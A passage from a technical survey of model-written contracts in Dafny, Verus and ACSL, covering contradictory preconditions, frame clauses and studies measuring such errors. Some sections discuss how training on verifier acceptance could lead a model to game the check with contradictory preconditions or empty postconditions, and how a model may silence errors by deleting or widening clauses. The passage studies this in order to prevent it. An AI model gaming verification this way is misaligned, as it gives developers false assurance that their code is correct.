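In Dafny, a developer can get much of this benefit by adding test calls with concrete arguments to a verified program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used test assertions to check the contracts that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote for 110 programs. Weak postconditions consistently made the tests fail, even when the method bodies verified. A few overly permissive preconditions were harder to catch, and adding calls that the verifier should reject helped with these.

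### How often contradictions appear in Verus contracts

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They took 762 tasks from five existing collections and tested five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-Reasoner. There were four workflows, but not every model ran in all of them. Runs with and without worked examples in the prompt counted as separate configurations, giving 18 configurations and 13,716 generated files. Verus accepted 7,134 of the files, and 7,081 of those contained an executable target function to evaluate.

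T1 proved the precondition false in about 0.1% of the 7,081 accepted files, which is between 4 and 10 contracts because the published figure is rounded. It proved none false in another 1,774 files whose proofs had failed, but a rate of 0.1% would have produced only one or two there, so this is weak evidence that the rates differ.

The 0.1% figure is a lower bound, because T1 misses contradictions that Z3 cannot derive. The comparison with the reference contracts gives a rough upper bound, because a contradictory precondition P cannot follow from a satisfiable reference P₀. Verus rejected at least one of the four implications between the generated and reference contracts in 3,765 of the accepted files. P₀ ⇒ P was among the rejected implications in 16.2% of these, which is about 610 files, or 8.6% of all accepted files. These 610 or so files must include every contradictory precondition, except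 where attempts never finished or the reference is itself contradictory.

The true rate is probably much closer to the lower bound. Most of the 610 rejections have more ordinary explanations, such as a precondition that is somewhat too narrow or a true implication that Z3 could not prove. Z3 also easily finds typical contradictions, such as two clashing bounds on one number. The ones it misses tend to involve a quantifier that it doesn't instantiate because no matching term is present.

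The opposite implication, P ⇒ P₀, failed much more often, in 51.1% of the 3,765 files, which suggests that the generated preconditions in those files are too permissive. The models probably tended to leave out input conditions that the code worked without. Filtering by the verifier probably doesn't explain most of the differences, because it tends to remove wide preconditions and keep narrow ones, which would make P₀ ⇒ P fail more often than P ⇒ P₀.

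Neither percentage is a rate of confirmed defects. A rejected implication means that a proof attempt failed, and Wang and colleagues use these failures to decide which contracts to inspect. Even when P ⇒ P₀ is false, the reference may be at fault. The accepted code handles the inputs that P allows and P₀ excludes, so the reference may exclude them needlessly, though the task may also exclude them deliberately.

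The references contain vacuous contracts too, which account for six of their 36 candidate defects. This category covers both contracts that admit no input and contracts that place no constraint on the output. Twenty others lacked a guarantee, seven stated a condition wrongly, and three concerned properties that a Verus contract cannot express. The 36 came from a sample of 61 that Wang and colleagues selected because they looked suspicious, so the six cases do not show how common vacuous contracts are in benchmarks generally.

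A vacuous reference can hide a vacuous generated contract. Wang and colleagues found 17 files whose generated contract was provably vacuous and also provably equivalent to the reference, so a comparison alone would have scored them as perfect. This is a reason to run T1 on the reference before using it to judge anything else.

### Missing input conditions

Two benchmarks that test contracts on concrete inputs show more clearly when a precondition is too permissive. One *VERINA* task is to remove the element at position `k` from an array, and the reference precondition requires `k` to be less than the array's length. For an array of five elements, `k < length - 1` wrongly excludes position 4, and `k < length + 1` wrongly admits position 5. Testing one valid and one invalid input is enough to tell these errors apart.

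Ye and colleagues found that models wrote correct preconditions more often than correct postconditions. Most input conditions are short, while a postcondition has to relate the output to the input. Their prompt told the models to make the precondition "as permissive as possible". This discourages narrow and contradictory preconditions, so the results may understate how often models write them without that instruction.

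*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, a model wrote a precondition and a postcondition in Verus from the English description, with no implementation to verify. The evaluator checked whether the contract accepted or rejected particular inputs and outputs. It first tried to settle each case by proof, and if that was inconclusive, it compiled the contract into ordinary Rust and ran it.

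Many of the invalid inputs came from a Codeforces contest feature that lets one competitor submit an input designed to break another's program. The site rejects such an input if it violates the limits in the problem statement. The rejected inputs are useful tests of a precondition because people wrote them for real programs and they had been rejected under the site's rules. The table gives the average share of tests that each model's contracts handled correctly and the share of problems for which the contract passed every test, including the postcondition tests.

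| Model | Valid inputs admitted | Invalid inputs rejected | Problems with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91.0% | 82.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 67.1% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.2% | 38.0% | 24.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 32.9% | 25.5% |

Contracts that do not compile fail in every column, and such errors were common among the last three models, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows. All six models did worse at rejecting invalid inputs than at admitting valid ones, most noticeably GPT-5.3 Codex. Agarwal and colleagues list three recurring failures in the contracts they studied: omitted input assumptions, postconditions that accept wrong outputs, and postconditions that reject correct ones.

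The feedback available to the models probably contributed to this pattern. Each model could test its draft on three sample cases, all valid, which would have exposed a contradictory precondition on the first sample but not a missing condition. A contradictory precondition rejects every valid input, so it scores zero in the second column. At most 7.4% of Gemini's contracts could therefore have had one, even if contradictions caused every failure in that column.

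A reviewing model is an unreliable substitute for these tests. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test.

Ye and colleagues call a precondition "sound" if it admits every valid input, whereas Agarwal and colleagues use the same word for a precondition that admits no invalid input.

Contradictory preconditions are also much rarer than missing postconditions. The pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues reran left out the `ensures` clause in 90.4% and 89.4% of accepted samples on two harder benchmarks, almost as often as on HumanEval. These rates mostly reflect the pipeline's design, because its example prompt relies on run-time tests instead of postconditions. The workflows in Wang and colleagues' experiments were meant to produce full contracts, but Verus still proved that the postcondition was always true in about 1.4%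 of accepted files, more than ten times the rate for false preconditions.

### Why training could change the rate

In ordinary use, language models seldom write preconditions that a verifier can prove contradictory. They more often leave out a condition on the input. But these measurements come from existing models that researchers prompted to write contracts, and none of the experiments trained a model on the verifier's verdict.

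Such training could make a rare error common. If a model writes a contradictory precondition once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one in a thousand independent attempts is about 63%, and a training run may sample far more than that. Any such attempt can pass whatever the body does, as long as Z3 finds the contradiction. Attempts without a contradiction pass less reliably. Verus accepted only about half of the files in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If acceptance is the only reward, training can favour the contradiction from the first time it appears.

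Empty postconditions are easier to write than contradictory preconditions and already more common, so training might reach that shortcut first. A reward that requires a meaningful postcondition would remove it and make a contradictory precondition a relatively better shortcut.

Adding T1 to the reward would remove the contradictions that Z3 can prove there, but not satisfiable preconditions that admit only the empty array or some other trivial case. Contradictions that Z3 finds in the body but misses in T1 would also remain, since the body can supply the term that T1 lacks. Requiring the precondition to admit several inputs from the task is safer, because no contradictory precondition can pass. But if the model can learn those inputs, it could still write a precondition that admits them and very little else.

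## What a contract leaves free to change in Dafny and Verus

Even if a precondition admits every valid input and the postcondition describes the result correctly, the code can still damage data that it should leave alone. *AutoFrame* (Rivera and Meyer, 2018) illustrates this with a bank account. A programmer will naturally write a postcondition requiring that a deposit of 100 euros raise the balance by 100. But this postcondition doesn't mention the account's number or the bank's address, so an implementation could change both and still satisfy it. Researchers call the task of specifying what stays unchanged, without listing it item by item, the frame problem.

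Rivera and Meyer credit Marvin Minsky with first describing the frame problem, in artificial intelligence, and quote John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's 1969 account of it. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another, McCarthy and Hayes had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m properties, they might have needed mn such assumptions. A program with 20 methods and 30 fields could likewise need 600.

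Postconditions can, in principle, specify what a method leaves unchanged. In Dafny, `old(e)` gives the value that `e` had when the method was called, so the postcondition `limit == old(limit)` requires `limit` to have the same value at the end of the call as at the start. But someone has to write such a clause for every field that a method leaves unchanged, and revisit every method when the class gains a field. Engel, Roth and colleagues add in *Verification of Modifies Clauses in Dynamic Logic with Non-rigid Functions* that this approach is impossible when the rest of the program is not entirely known, which is common in modular verification.

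A frame clause works the other way round. It lists the locations that may change, and the verifier treats all other existing locations as fixed. Let F(s) be the set of listed locations, evaluated in the starting state s. The obligation for the body becomes:

P(s) ∧ C(s, s′) ⇒ Q(s, s′) ∧ (s′(ℓ) = s(ℓ) for every location ℓ that exists in s and lies outside F(s))

After a call, the caller may assume everything to the right of the arrow. A location in F(s) that Q does not constrain can hold any value.

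### Dafny's clauses and their defaults

Dafny's frame clauses are based on dynamic frames, which Ioannis Kassios introduced in 2006. Leino explains that a frame is a set of memory locations, and that it is called dynamic because the set can change as the program runs. For example, a linked list can have a ghost field, which exists only for verification, called `footprint` that holds the set of the list's nodes. A method that rearranges the list declares `modifies footprint`, and the clause remains correct however many nodes the list has.

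It is easy to assume that a Dafny method with no `modifies` clause may change anything. The opposite is true. According to Dafny's reference manual, a missing `modifies` clause means the empty set, so Dafny rejects this method:

```dafny
method SetFirst(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures a[0] == 9
{
  a[0] := 9;  // rejected: a is not in the frame
}
```

The rule covers only the heap, where arrays and objects are stored. A method can always assign to its local variables and write to any object it allocates. In Leino's list example, a method that puts a new node in front of an existing list therefore needs no `modifies` clause.

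Dafny's rule is also slightly stricter than the formula, because `modifies` restricts all writes, even those that leave the final value unchanged. A method that overwrites `a[0]` and later restores it still needs `modifies a`. Its caller then can't rely on the elements of `a` being unchanged unless a postcondition guarantees it. According to the manual, ACSL, a specification language for C, uses the looser meaning, which allows temporary changes.

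Frame expressions refer to the state at the start of the call, which makes linked data tricky. If an object has a field `next`, then `modifies next` lets the method change the fields of the object that `next` points to, but not the field `next` itself. Engel and colleagues give a three-line Java method whose first line redirects the current object's `next` field and whose second line assigns to `b.next.next`. If `b` is the current object, the second line writes to what was `b.next.next.next` at the start, so the frame clause must include that location as well as `b.next.next`.

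The `reads` clause limits what a function's value may depend on. Without one, Dafny rejects any function body that depends on mutable heap data. A method without a `reads` clause may read anything, but one can be added, mainly to show that the code is safe to run concurrently.

In some other languages, omitting the clause leaves memory open to change. The ACSL specification from Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, leaves the frame unspecified when `assigns` is missing. A function with no body may then modify "everything", which makes it practically impossible to verify its callers. If there is a body, tools have to estimate the frame from the code. A 2014 reply on the Frama-C mailing list also treats a missing clause as no restriction. The documentation of JML, a specification language for Java, describes the interpretation that permits the most implementations as a reasonable default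 for omitted clauses in lightweight contracts. According to a footnote in the JML manual, early versions treated a missing `assignable` clause differently. CPROVER's *Assigns Clauses* states that CBMC, another verifier for C, does not let a function with no `assigns` clause assign to anything, unlike Frama-C.

| Language or tool | Missing clause | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `modifies` on a method | no existing object may change |
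| Dafny | `modifies` on a loop | same frame as the enclosing method or loop |
| Dafny | `reads` on a function | no dependence on mutable heap data |
| Dafny | `reads` on a method | may read anything |
| ACSL | `assigns` on a function without a body | everything may change |
| ACSL | `assigns` on a function with a body | tools estimate the frame from the code |
| JML | `assignable` on a method | any location may change |
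| CBMC | `assigns` on a function | no location may change |

A model trained on examples in several of these languages could easily mix up the defaults. In Dafny, the verifier usually reports the mistake as an error, because it checks the body against the empty frame.

### A correct frame with an incomplete postcondition

The usual repair for the rejected `SetFirst` is to add `modifies a`. The clause is correct, since the method has to write to the array. But it covers every element, and the postcondition mentions only one:

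```dafny
method SetFirst(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
  modifies a
  ensures a[0] == 9
{
  a[0] := 9;
  forall i | 1 <= i < a.Length { a[i] := 0; }
}
```

The last line sets all the other elements to zero, so [5, 3, 7] becomes [9, 0, 0]. Dafny accepts the method because it writes only to `a`, which the frame allows, and the first element is 9 as required.

One more postcondition closes the gap:

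```dafny
  ensures forall i :: 1 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] == old(a[i])
```

For i = 1 and the array [5, 3, 7], this clause requires 0 == 3, so Dafny now rejects the body. Deleting the line that writes the zeros makes Dafny accept the method again. A single clause can also describe the whole array. For example, `ensures a[..] == old(a[..])[0 := 9]` requires the final contents to be the original contents with 9 at position 0.

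In Dafny, the postcondition `a[i] == old(a)[i]` is true of every method body because `old` applies to the array reference, not the element. The method cannot make the parameter `a` refer to a different array, so `old(a)[i]` reads the current element. Dafny warns that `old` has no effect there, but a pipeline that checks only for errors could miss the warning. In ACSL, applying the `\at` operator to a pointer similarly preserves the old pointer but not the data it points to.

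In Dafny, the postcondition has to state which array elements stay unchanged, because a `modifies` clause can name a single field of an object but, according to the manual, not a single array element. ACSL can specify a range of elements, as in `assigns t[0..n-1]`, so an ACSL frame for a function that changes only the first element could list `a[0]` alone.

A caller shows what is missing:

```dafny
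method Caller()
{
  var a := new int[] [5, 3, 7];
  SetFirst(a);
  assert a[0] == 9;  // follows from the contract
  assert a[1] == 3;  // rejected under the weaker contract
}
```

At the call, the verifier replaces every location in the callee's frame with an unknown value and then assumes the postcondition. Engel and colleagues call this replacement an anonymising update, and in other tools it is called havoc. The array's length stays known because Dafny arrays have a fixed length. With the weaker contract, the verifier can then establish only that `a` has three elements and the first is 9. The second assertion fails even if the body doesn't change `a[1]`.

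As with contradictory preconditions, verifying a caller can therefore expose the gap, but only if the file contains a caller whose proof needs one of the missing facts. A unit test can miss the damage if it checks only `a[0]` or uses an array of length one.

A sorting method has to move elements, but its contract should still require each value to occur as often after the call as before. In Dafny, the clause is `ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`. Without it, a postcondition that requires only sorted output would allow the method to fill the array with zeros.

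Leaving something open can also be deliberate. Leino's method for reversing a linked list in place is allowed to change every node. Its postcondition fixes the length of the returned list and the position of every element, but leaves open whether the original reference is still a valid list. The caller therefore can't keep using that reference as a list, which is sensible because the method has redirected the links. A contract for a method that uses an array as scratch space could also leave the array's final contents open. Whether the missing clause in `SetFirst` is a defect depends on the task, and "set the first element to 9" implies that the other elements should stay the same.

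### Why preserving data takes extra proof

A contract that preserves more data can require more from the proof, especially when the method contains a loop. A method adapted from Dafny's answer to a frequently asked question prints a greeting `c.n` times and then adds one to `c.n`:

```dafny
method GreetAndCount(c: Counter)
  modifies c
  ensures c.n == 1 + old(c.n)
{
  for i := 0 to c.n
    invariant c.n == old(c.n)
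  {
    Greet();
  }
  c.n := c.n + 1;
}
```

The proof fails without the invariant, even though the loop never modifies the counter. A loop with no `modifies` clause inherits the method's frame, which includes `c`, so Dafny must allow for any change to `c.n` that the invariants do not exclude. Dafny does not infer the invariant, but the programmer can supply it or write `modifies {}` on the loop, which states that the loop changes no existing object.

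A model that revises its answer after each verifier error can sometimes clear the error most easily by deleting the postcondition that requires the data to be preserved. Widening the frame weakens the contract in the same way, because a body that meets its contract with frame F also meets it with any larger frame. The verifier can therefore detect a frame that is too narrow for the code, but not one that is wider than the task requires.

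### Frames that are too wide

The clause `modifies this` covers every field of the current object. It is convenient, and in a small class it looks harmless:

```dafny
class Account {
  var balance: int
  var limit: int

  method Deposit(amount: int)
    requires amount > 0
    modifies this
    ensures balance == old(balance) + amount
  {
    balance := balance + amount;
    limit := 0;
  }
}
```

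Dafny accepts the method although it wipes out the account's limit. In Leino's original version of Dafny, frames always covered whole objects. Current Dafny can restrict the frame to one field, with a backquote before the field's name:

```dafny
    modifies `balance
```

With this clause, Dafny rejects the assignment to `limit`. Keeping `modifies this` and adding `ensures limit == old(limit)` would be just as strong for the current class, but the two contracts differ if somebody later adds a field called `owner`. The narrow frame prevents `Deposit` from changing the new field, while the wider frame allows the change until somebody adds another postcondition. Rivera and Meyer make the same objection to contracts that list unchanged properties one by one, and note that inheritance worsens the problem because a descendant class can add fields.

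Methods on data structures made of several objects often need a wide frame. A method on a linked list may need `modifies footprint` because the node it will update is not known in advance. The postcondition then has to describe the contents of the list, as in Leino's reversal example.

Leino's idiom for such methods includes another clause that is easy to forget:

```dafny
    modifies footprint
    ensures fresh(footprint - old(footprint))
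```

The second line requires any object added to the footprint to be new, so a method cannot add objects that the caller already uses elsewhere. Without this line, a method could link the nodes of a second list into the first and add them to the first list's footprint. Even if the method wrote to none of those nodes, a later call allowed to modify the first list's footprint could change the second list, so the caller could no longer prove that the second list stays unchanged.

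A tool can also infer frames from the code. Rivera and Meyer's AutoFrame does this for Eiffel, an object-oriented language with built-in contracts, by analysing which locations each routine may change, including those it can reach under more than one name. In about 25 seconds, it reconstructed all 169 frame clauses that people had written by hand in an 8,000-line library for a full correctness proof. This removes much of the tedious work, but an inferred frame describes what the code does, so for the faulty `Deposit` it would include both `balance` and `limit`. A reviewer could notice the unexpected `limit`, but checking the code against that frame would not expose the bug.

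### What a caller learns from `reads`

A `modifies` clause tells the caller which data a method may change. To work out whether a fact about some data still holds, Dafny also needs to know which data the fact depends on, and `reads` supplies this. The reference manual motivates the clause with two arrays, one of which is sorted. In code, the situation might look like this:

```dafny
predicate Sorted(a: array<int>)
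  reads a
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
}

method SetOther(a: array<int>, b: array<int>)
  requires a != b && b.Length > 0
  requires Sorted(a)
  modifies b
  ensures Sorted(a)
{
  b[0] := 9;
}
```

The value of `Sorted(a)` depends only on `a`, and the method writes only to `b`. Since the two are different arrays, `Sorted(a)` is still true at the end. The condition `a != b` is necessary because otherwise both parameters could refer to the array [5, 7], which the method would turn into the unsorted array [9, 7].

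Dafny gives the solver this reasoning as an axiom for each function. In simplified form, if two states agree on every location in the function's `reads` set, the function has the same value in both. The axiom lets the solver establish that a fact about the function still holds after an assignment or a method call, without using the function's definition again.

Leino shows how this works for one object built on another. An object of class `Bill` contains a number `x` and an object `c` of class `Coo`. Its `Valid()` predicate requires `c` to be valid and the `Bill` object to lie outside `c.footprint`. The method `Mutate` in `Bill` does two things of interest:

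1. It adds one to `x`. The predicate `c.Valid()` may read only `c` and the objects in its footprint, and the `Bill` object is not among them, so `c` is still valid.
2. It calls `c.Mutate()`, which requires `c` to be valid and may modify only `c.footprint`. The `Bill` object is outside that frame, so `x` keeps its new value.

The first step uses `reads` and the second uses `modifies`. If the predicate in `Coo` had the clause `reads *`, which permits it to read anything, the axiom would no longer help with the first step. Dafny could not prove from that clause that `c` stays valid after one is added to `x`.

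For a short, visible definition such as `Sorted`, the solver may still prove the property by expanding the definition and checking the elements. This is harder with recursive definitions, and impossible if the programmer has hidden the definition. The manual says that `reads *` makes it "next to impossible" to use many functions, particularly recursive ones, although the feature is sound.

An overly broad `reads` clause makes callers lose facts, so correct programs fail to verify. Unlike an overly broad `modifies` clause, it cannot permit unwanted changes, because functions have no side effects. If a model adds `reads *` to silence an error about a missing clause, the function may be accepted, but its callers may fail to verify later.

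### Frames of trusted functions

Dafny's strict defaults are safe when it can check the body. For a trusted function there is no body to check, and an omission becomes an unverified assumption. Suppose a developer replaces `SetFirst` with foreign code and forgets the frame clause:

```dafny
method {:extern} {:axiom} SetFirstFast(a: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures a[0] == 9
  // "modifies a" is missing

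method CallFast()
{
  var a := new int[] [5, 3, 7];
  SetFirstFast(a);
  assert a[0] == 5;  // accepted: a is outside the frame
  assert a[0] == 9;  // accepted: this is the postcondition
  assert false;      // accepted: 5 is not 9
}
```

The empty frame contradicts the postcondition, so the verifier proves everything after the call vacuously. This happens even though the precondition admits every non-empty array and the postcondition correctly describes the foreign code.

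Removing the postcondition would leave a contract with no clauses and remove the contradiction, but Dafny would still prove that `a[0]` is 5, which is false when the program runs. This error may be harder to notice than the contradiction, because the remaining assumptions are consistent and an added `assert false` would fail as it should. ACSL has a safer default. If a function has no body and no `assigns` clause, its callers cannot assume that anything stayed the same.

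A missing `reads` clause on a trusted function can cause a contradiction as well:

```dafny
function {:extern} {:axiom} First(a: array<int>): int
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures First(a) == a[0]
  // "reads a" is missing
```

If `a[0]` is 5, the postcondition gives `First(a) == 5`. After the assignment `a[0] := 6`, it gives `First(a) == 6`. But a function with an empty `reads` set has the same value before and after any write to the heap, so 5 would have to equal 6.

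Dafny's own test suite contained this kind of error. A change to Dafny by samuelchassot (2025) makes the verifier check the postconditions of functions without bodies against their `reads` clauses. The new check flagged two external functions in an existing test. One lacked a `reads` clause, which had made it possible to derive `false`. The other's contract implied that the function allocated a new object, which Dafny functions may not do. The fix turned both into methods.

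Dafny has no comparable check for whether a foreign method's `modifies` clause is right, since that depends on code outside Dafny. A reviewer has to compare the clause with the foreign implementation, or a test has to check that data not covered by the clause stays the same.

### Mutable references in Verus

Verus has no `modifies` clause for ordinary functions. It relies on Rust's ownership rules, which *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) summarises as "aliasing XOR mutability". The program can have several references to the same data or change it through one reference, but not both at once. A function that receives `&Account`, a shared reference, can normally only read the account. To change it, the function needs `&mut Account`, a mutable reference, and while that reference is in use, nothing else in the program can access the account.

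Parameter types in Verus therefore make much of a frame clause unnecessary. If a caller passes a mutable reference to one account, Verus treats every other account as unchanged. The caller needs no condition like `a != b`, because the Rust compiler rejects a call that passes two mutable references to the same account.

But the function may change everything behind a mutable reference, just as a Dafny method may change every field under `modifies this`. Here is the faulty deposit in Verus:

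```rust
struct Account { balance: u64, limit: u64 }

fn deposit(acc: &mut Account, amount: u64)
    requires
        acc.balance + amount <= u64::MAX,
    ensures
        final(acc).balance == old(acc).balance + amount,
{
    acc.balance = acc.balance + amount;
    acc.limit = 0;
}
```

The precondition rules out overflow. In the postcondition, `old(acc)` is the account before the call and `final(acc)` is the account after it. For an account with balance 100 and limit 50, a deposit of 20 produces balance 120 and limit 0. The postcondition requires only that 120 == 100 + 20, so Verus accepts the function.

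Adding `final(acc).limit == old(acc).limit` makes Verus reject the body, since 0 is not 50. As in Dafny, this clause protects only the field it mentions. A more robust version describes the whole account:

```rust
    ensures
        *final(acc) == (Account {
            balance: (old(acc).balance + amount) as u64,
            limit: old(acc).limit,
        }),
```

If someone adds a field to `Account`, Rust will not compile this expression until it includes the new field, so the programmer has to decide what a deposit does to that field.

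A helper function can also take a narrower parameter. If it receives `&mut u64` and the caller passes `&mut acc.balance`, it cannot access the account's limit. This is the closest counterpart to Dafny's single-field frame, and the Rust compiler enforces it before Verus proves anything.

Code with a mutable reference to a vector, Rust's growable array, can also change the vector's length. If a Verus version of `SetFirst` ensures only that the first element is 9, it could change [5, 3, 7] to [9, 0, 0], or delete two elements and leave [9]. The contract needs to require that the length and the other elements stay the same. *Mutable references*, a chapter of the Verus guide, does both with one sequence update. For `SetFirst`, the clause would be `final(v)@ == old(v)@.update(0, 9)`, where `@` gives the vector's contents as a mathematical sequence.

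The chapter also covers functions that return a mutable reference to part of their input. In its example, given here with different names, a function receives a pair and returns a reference to the first component:

```rust
fn first_mut<S, T>(p: &mut (S, T)) -> (r: &mut S)
    ensures
        *r == old(p).0,
        *final(p) == (*final(r), old(p).1),
{
    &mut p.0
}
```

When this function returns, the pair's final value is not yet determined, because the caller can still write through `r`. The last clause therefore specifies that the first component will be whatever the caller finally stores through `r`, and that the second will be what it was at the start. If the pair is (10, 20) and the caller writes 100 through `r`, Verus can prove that the result is (100, 20). Without the guarantee about the second component, Verus could not prove that it is still 20.

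The notation for these values has changed. An older page of the guide, Verus' *Requires and ensures with mutable references*, specifies an increment like this:

```rust
    requires *old(a) < u32::MAX,
    ensures *a == *old(a) + 1,
```

In current Verus, the same contract is:

```rust
    requires *a < u32::MAX,
    ensures *final(a) == *old(a) + 1,
```

In older Verus code, `*a` in a postcondition meant the value after the call. According to the current guide, this turned out to be incompatible with the formal theory that Verus later adopted. A parameter in a contract now always refers to its value at the start of the call, but because readers might expect the updated value, Verus rejects a bare `*a` in a postcondition and requires `old` or `final`. Models trained on older code will presumably keep producing the bare form for a while, and they will get an error. Without the ban, the meaning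 of that code would have changed silently.

Some Rust types, such as `Cell` and `Mutex` in the standard library, allow code to change data through a shared reference. This is called interior mutability. When a function takes a shared reference to one of these types, the parameter type no longer shows what stays the same.

Verus' own library handles this in two main ways. Its `PCell` type separates the cell from a ghost permission that records what the cell contains. A function needs a mutable reference to the permission to write to the cell, so the parameter list again shows the frame, and the contract has to describe the permission's final value. Other types, including Verus' locks, attach a fixed condition to the contents. A function that acquires the lock may assume that condition and must restore it before releasing the lock. If the condition on a locked account is only that the balance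 does not exceed some maximum, any function that can acquire the lock may set the account's limit to 0, and the next function to acquire the lock can assume nothing about the limit.

For trusted functions, Verus' treatment of mutable references is safer than Dafny's empty default frame. If a trusted function takes `&mut Account` and its contract doesn't constrain the final value, Verus assumes nothing about that value, so the caller may lack facts it needs but doesn't get false ones. Shared references can still lead to false conclusions, because Verus treats ordinary data behind them as fixed during a call. If a trusted body uses interior mutability or unsafe code to change something that the contracts describe as part of that data, the caller can still prove that it hasn't changed.

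## How often model-written contracts get the frame wrong

The most direct measurement of frame errors in model-written contracts comes from C, and there is less evidence for Dafny and Verus. Researchers have counted failed proofs involving frames and built checks that can detect some frame errors. But none of these studies reports how many accepted Dafny or Verus contracts allow a method to change data that the task requires it to preserve.

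The C results are only a rough guide to Dafny and Verus, because a missing frame clause can go unnoticed in ACSL but usually makes the proof fail in Dafny, where the frame is empty by default.

### Missing and incomplete clauses in C

Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, tested model-written ACSL contracts for 84 functions from nine real C programs, including parts of an embedded operating system, a certificate parser and an encryption routine. They also tested 51 small functions from a Frama-C tutorial suite. They call a function "frame-error-free" if it passes three checks:

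1. Frama-C gives no warning that the `assigns` clause is missing or incomplete.
2. Frama-C proves that the function and its loops write only to the listed locations, taking at most 30 seconds per obligation.
3. Frama-C's value analysis finds no mismatch between the inputs that affect each written value and the inputs that the contract lists.

The third check concerns ACSL's `\from`, which has no counterpart in Dafny's `modifies` clause. The clause `assigns *dest \from *src` means that only `*dest` may change and that its new value may depend only on `*src`.

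Zhou and colleagues compared their own system, AutoFraming, with two earlier ones, AutoSpec and Preguss, which also combine a language model with program analysis and verifier feedback. The table gives the number of functions with error-free frames.

| System | Real-world functions (of 84) | Tutorial functions (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | not tested | 23 |
| Preguss | 28 | 41 |
| AutoFraming with GPT-5.2 | 77 | 48 |
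| AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 49 |

Of the 84 real-world functions, 51 had a missing or incomplete `assigns` clause in the contracts Preguss wrote, and another five failed a proof or dependency check on their frames. Frama-C still proved 94.0% of the obligations from these contracts, a good result by the usual measure. A missing clause hardly affects that share because it creates no obligation that could fail. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the frames with AutoFraming, 80 of the 84 functions had error-free frames. The number of obligations rose from 1,378 to 1,687, and the share proved rose to 96.8%.

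A contract could count among the 51 failures either because it allowed a function to change the wrong memory or because it listed the right locations but omitted the `\from` part. The published counts do not separate the two faults. Zhou and colleagues designed AutoFraming to pass these checks, whereas the earlier systems focused on functional contracts and loop invariants. A fairer baseline is a model that revises its contract using Frama-C's feedback, without AutoFraming's analysis. It produced error-free frames for 53 of the 84 functions, leaving errors in more than a third.

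Zhou and colleagues also excluded some of the hardest functions from the benchmark, namely those whose frames need a user-defined recursive predicate. Engineers typically write such predicates to describe linked lists and similar structures. Preguss produced error-free frames for only 3.3% of the excluded functions.

### Fixing the frame before the model writes the rest

AutoFraming works out the frame by analysing the code instead of asking the model for it. For each function, it builds a graph that combines the code's syntax, the possible orders of execution and the flow of data. It uses this graph to derive which parameters and global variables the function uses, which parts of memory the function reads or writes through them, and which inputs affect each written value.

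The tool also looks for pairs of pointers that could interfere if their memory overlapped. A pair counts if the function writes through one pointer and either writes through the other or uses data from it to produce a written value. The tool discards pairs with clearly different types, such as `int *` and `double *`, unless the function contains casts or similar operations that could make them overlap. Without this filtering, the contract would forbid harmless calls in which two unrelated parameters share memory.

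The tool then turns the results into `assigns` clauses and preconditions that require certain regions to be separate. The model writes the rest of the contract, including loop invariants and simple postconditions, only after this step. If Frama-C reports a failure, the model may revise its work, but the tool accepts a revision only if it keeps the generated frame conditions and proves at least one more obligation without losing any earlier proof. The model therefore can't silence an error by deleting or widening a frame clause.

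To find out which step mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system and reran it on the 84 functions:

| Version | Functions with error-free frames |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78 |
| Model receives the analysis but writes the frame clauses itself | 54 |
| Model works from verifier feedback alone | 53 |
| System generates frame clauses without the graph analysis | 48 |

Giving the models the analysis raised the count by only one function, from 53 with feedback alone to 54. Turning the analysis into fixed clauses added another 24. The models apparently had more trouble expressing the frame correctly in ACSL than obtaining the facts about the code. The differences among 48, 53 and 54 may be due to chance.

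Most failures in the reduced versions were in the `assigns` clauses. Some clauses listed the right location without its `\from` part. Others got the location wrong. One covered `round_keys[0..10]` but missed the array's second dimension, and another declared `assigns \nothing` for a function that writes two outputs.

Some of the full system's remaining failures involve correct frames. `memb_alloc` writes to an array range whose upper bound is a field in memory, and Frama-C could not confirm that the `assigns` clause covered the range. For `set_iv`, which fills a 16-byte array, the analysis produced `assigns iv[0..15]`. Gemini kept this clause and the proof succeeded at once. GPT-5.2 split it into four ranges to match the four write statements in the body, and the proof timed out.

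These frames come from the code, like those that Rivera and Meyer's AutoFrame infers, so "error-free" in this experiment means that a frame agrees with the code. The three checks don't test whether the task permits every change.

### An output that overwrites an input

Zhou and colleagues' motivating example shows that a contract can list exactly the right location and still permit a call that gives the wrong answer. The function `parse_value` takes a buffer `buf`, its length `len` and a pointer `eaten`. It adds the first two numbers in the buffer and stores the sum where `eaten` points. After checking its arguments, it does this with two assignments, simplified here by leaving out a type conversion:

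```c
*eaten = buf[0];
*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];
```

Preguss wrote a contract that requires both pointers to be valid and includes `assigns *eaten`. Frama-C proved all of it. If the buffer holds [3, 5] and `eaten` points to a separate variable, the function stores 8 there. But the contract also allows the call `parse_value(buf, 2, &buf[1])`, in which `eaten` points to the buffer's second element:

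1. The first assignment copies 3 into `*eaten`, which is also `buf[1]`. The buffer now holds [3, 3].
2. The second assignment adds `*eaten` and `buf[1]`. Both are now 3, so the function stores 6.

The intended result was 8. The `assigns` clause is correct in both calls, since the function writes only to `*eaten`. The trouble is aliasing, which means that two names refer to the same memory. The function overwrites one of its inputs before it has finished reading, and no list of permitted writes can prevent that. The contract needs another precondition:

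```c
requires \separated(buf + (0..len-1), eaten);
```

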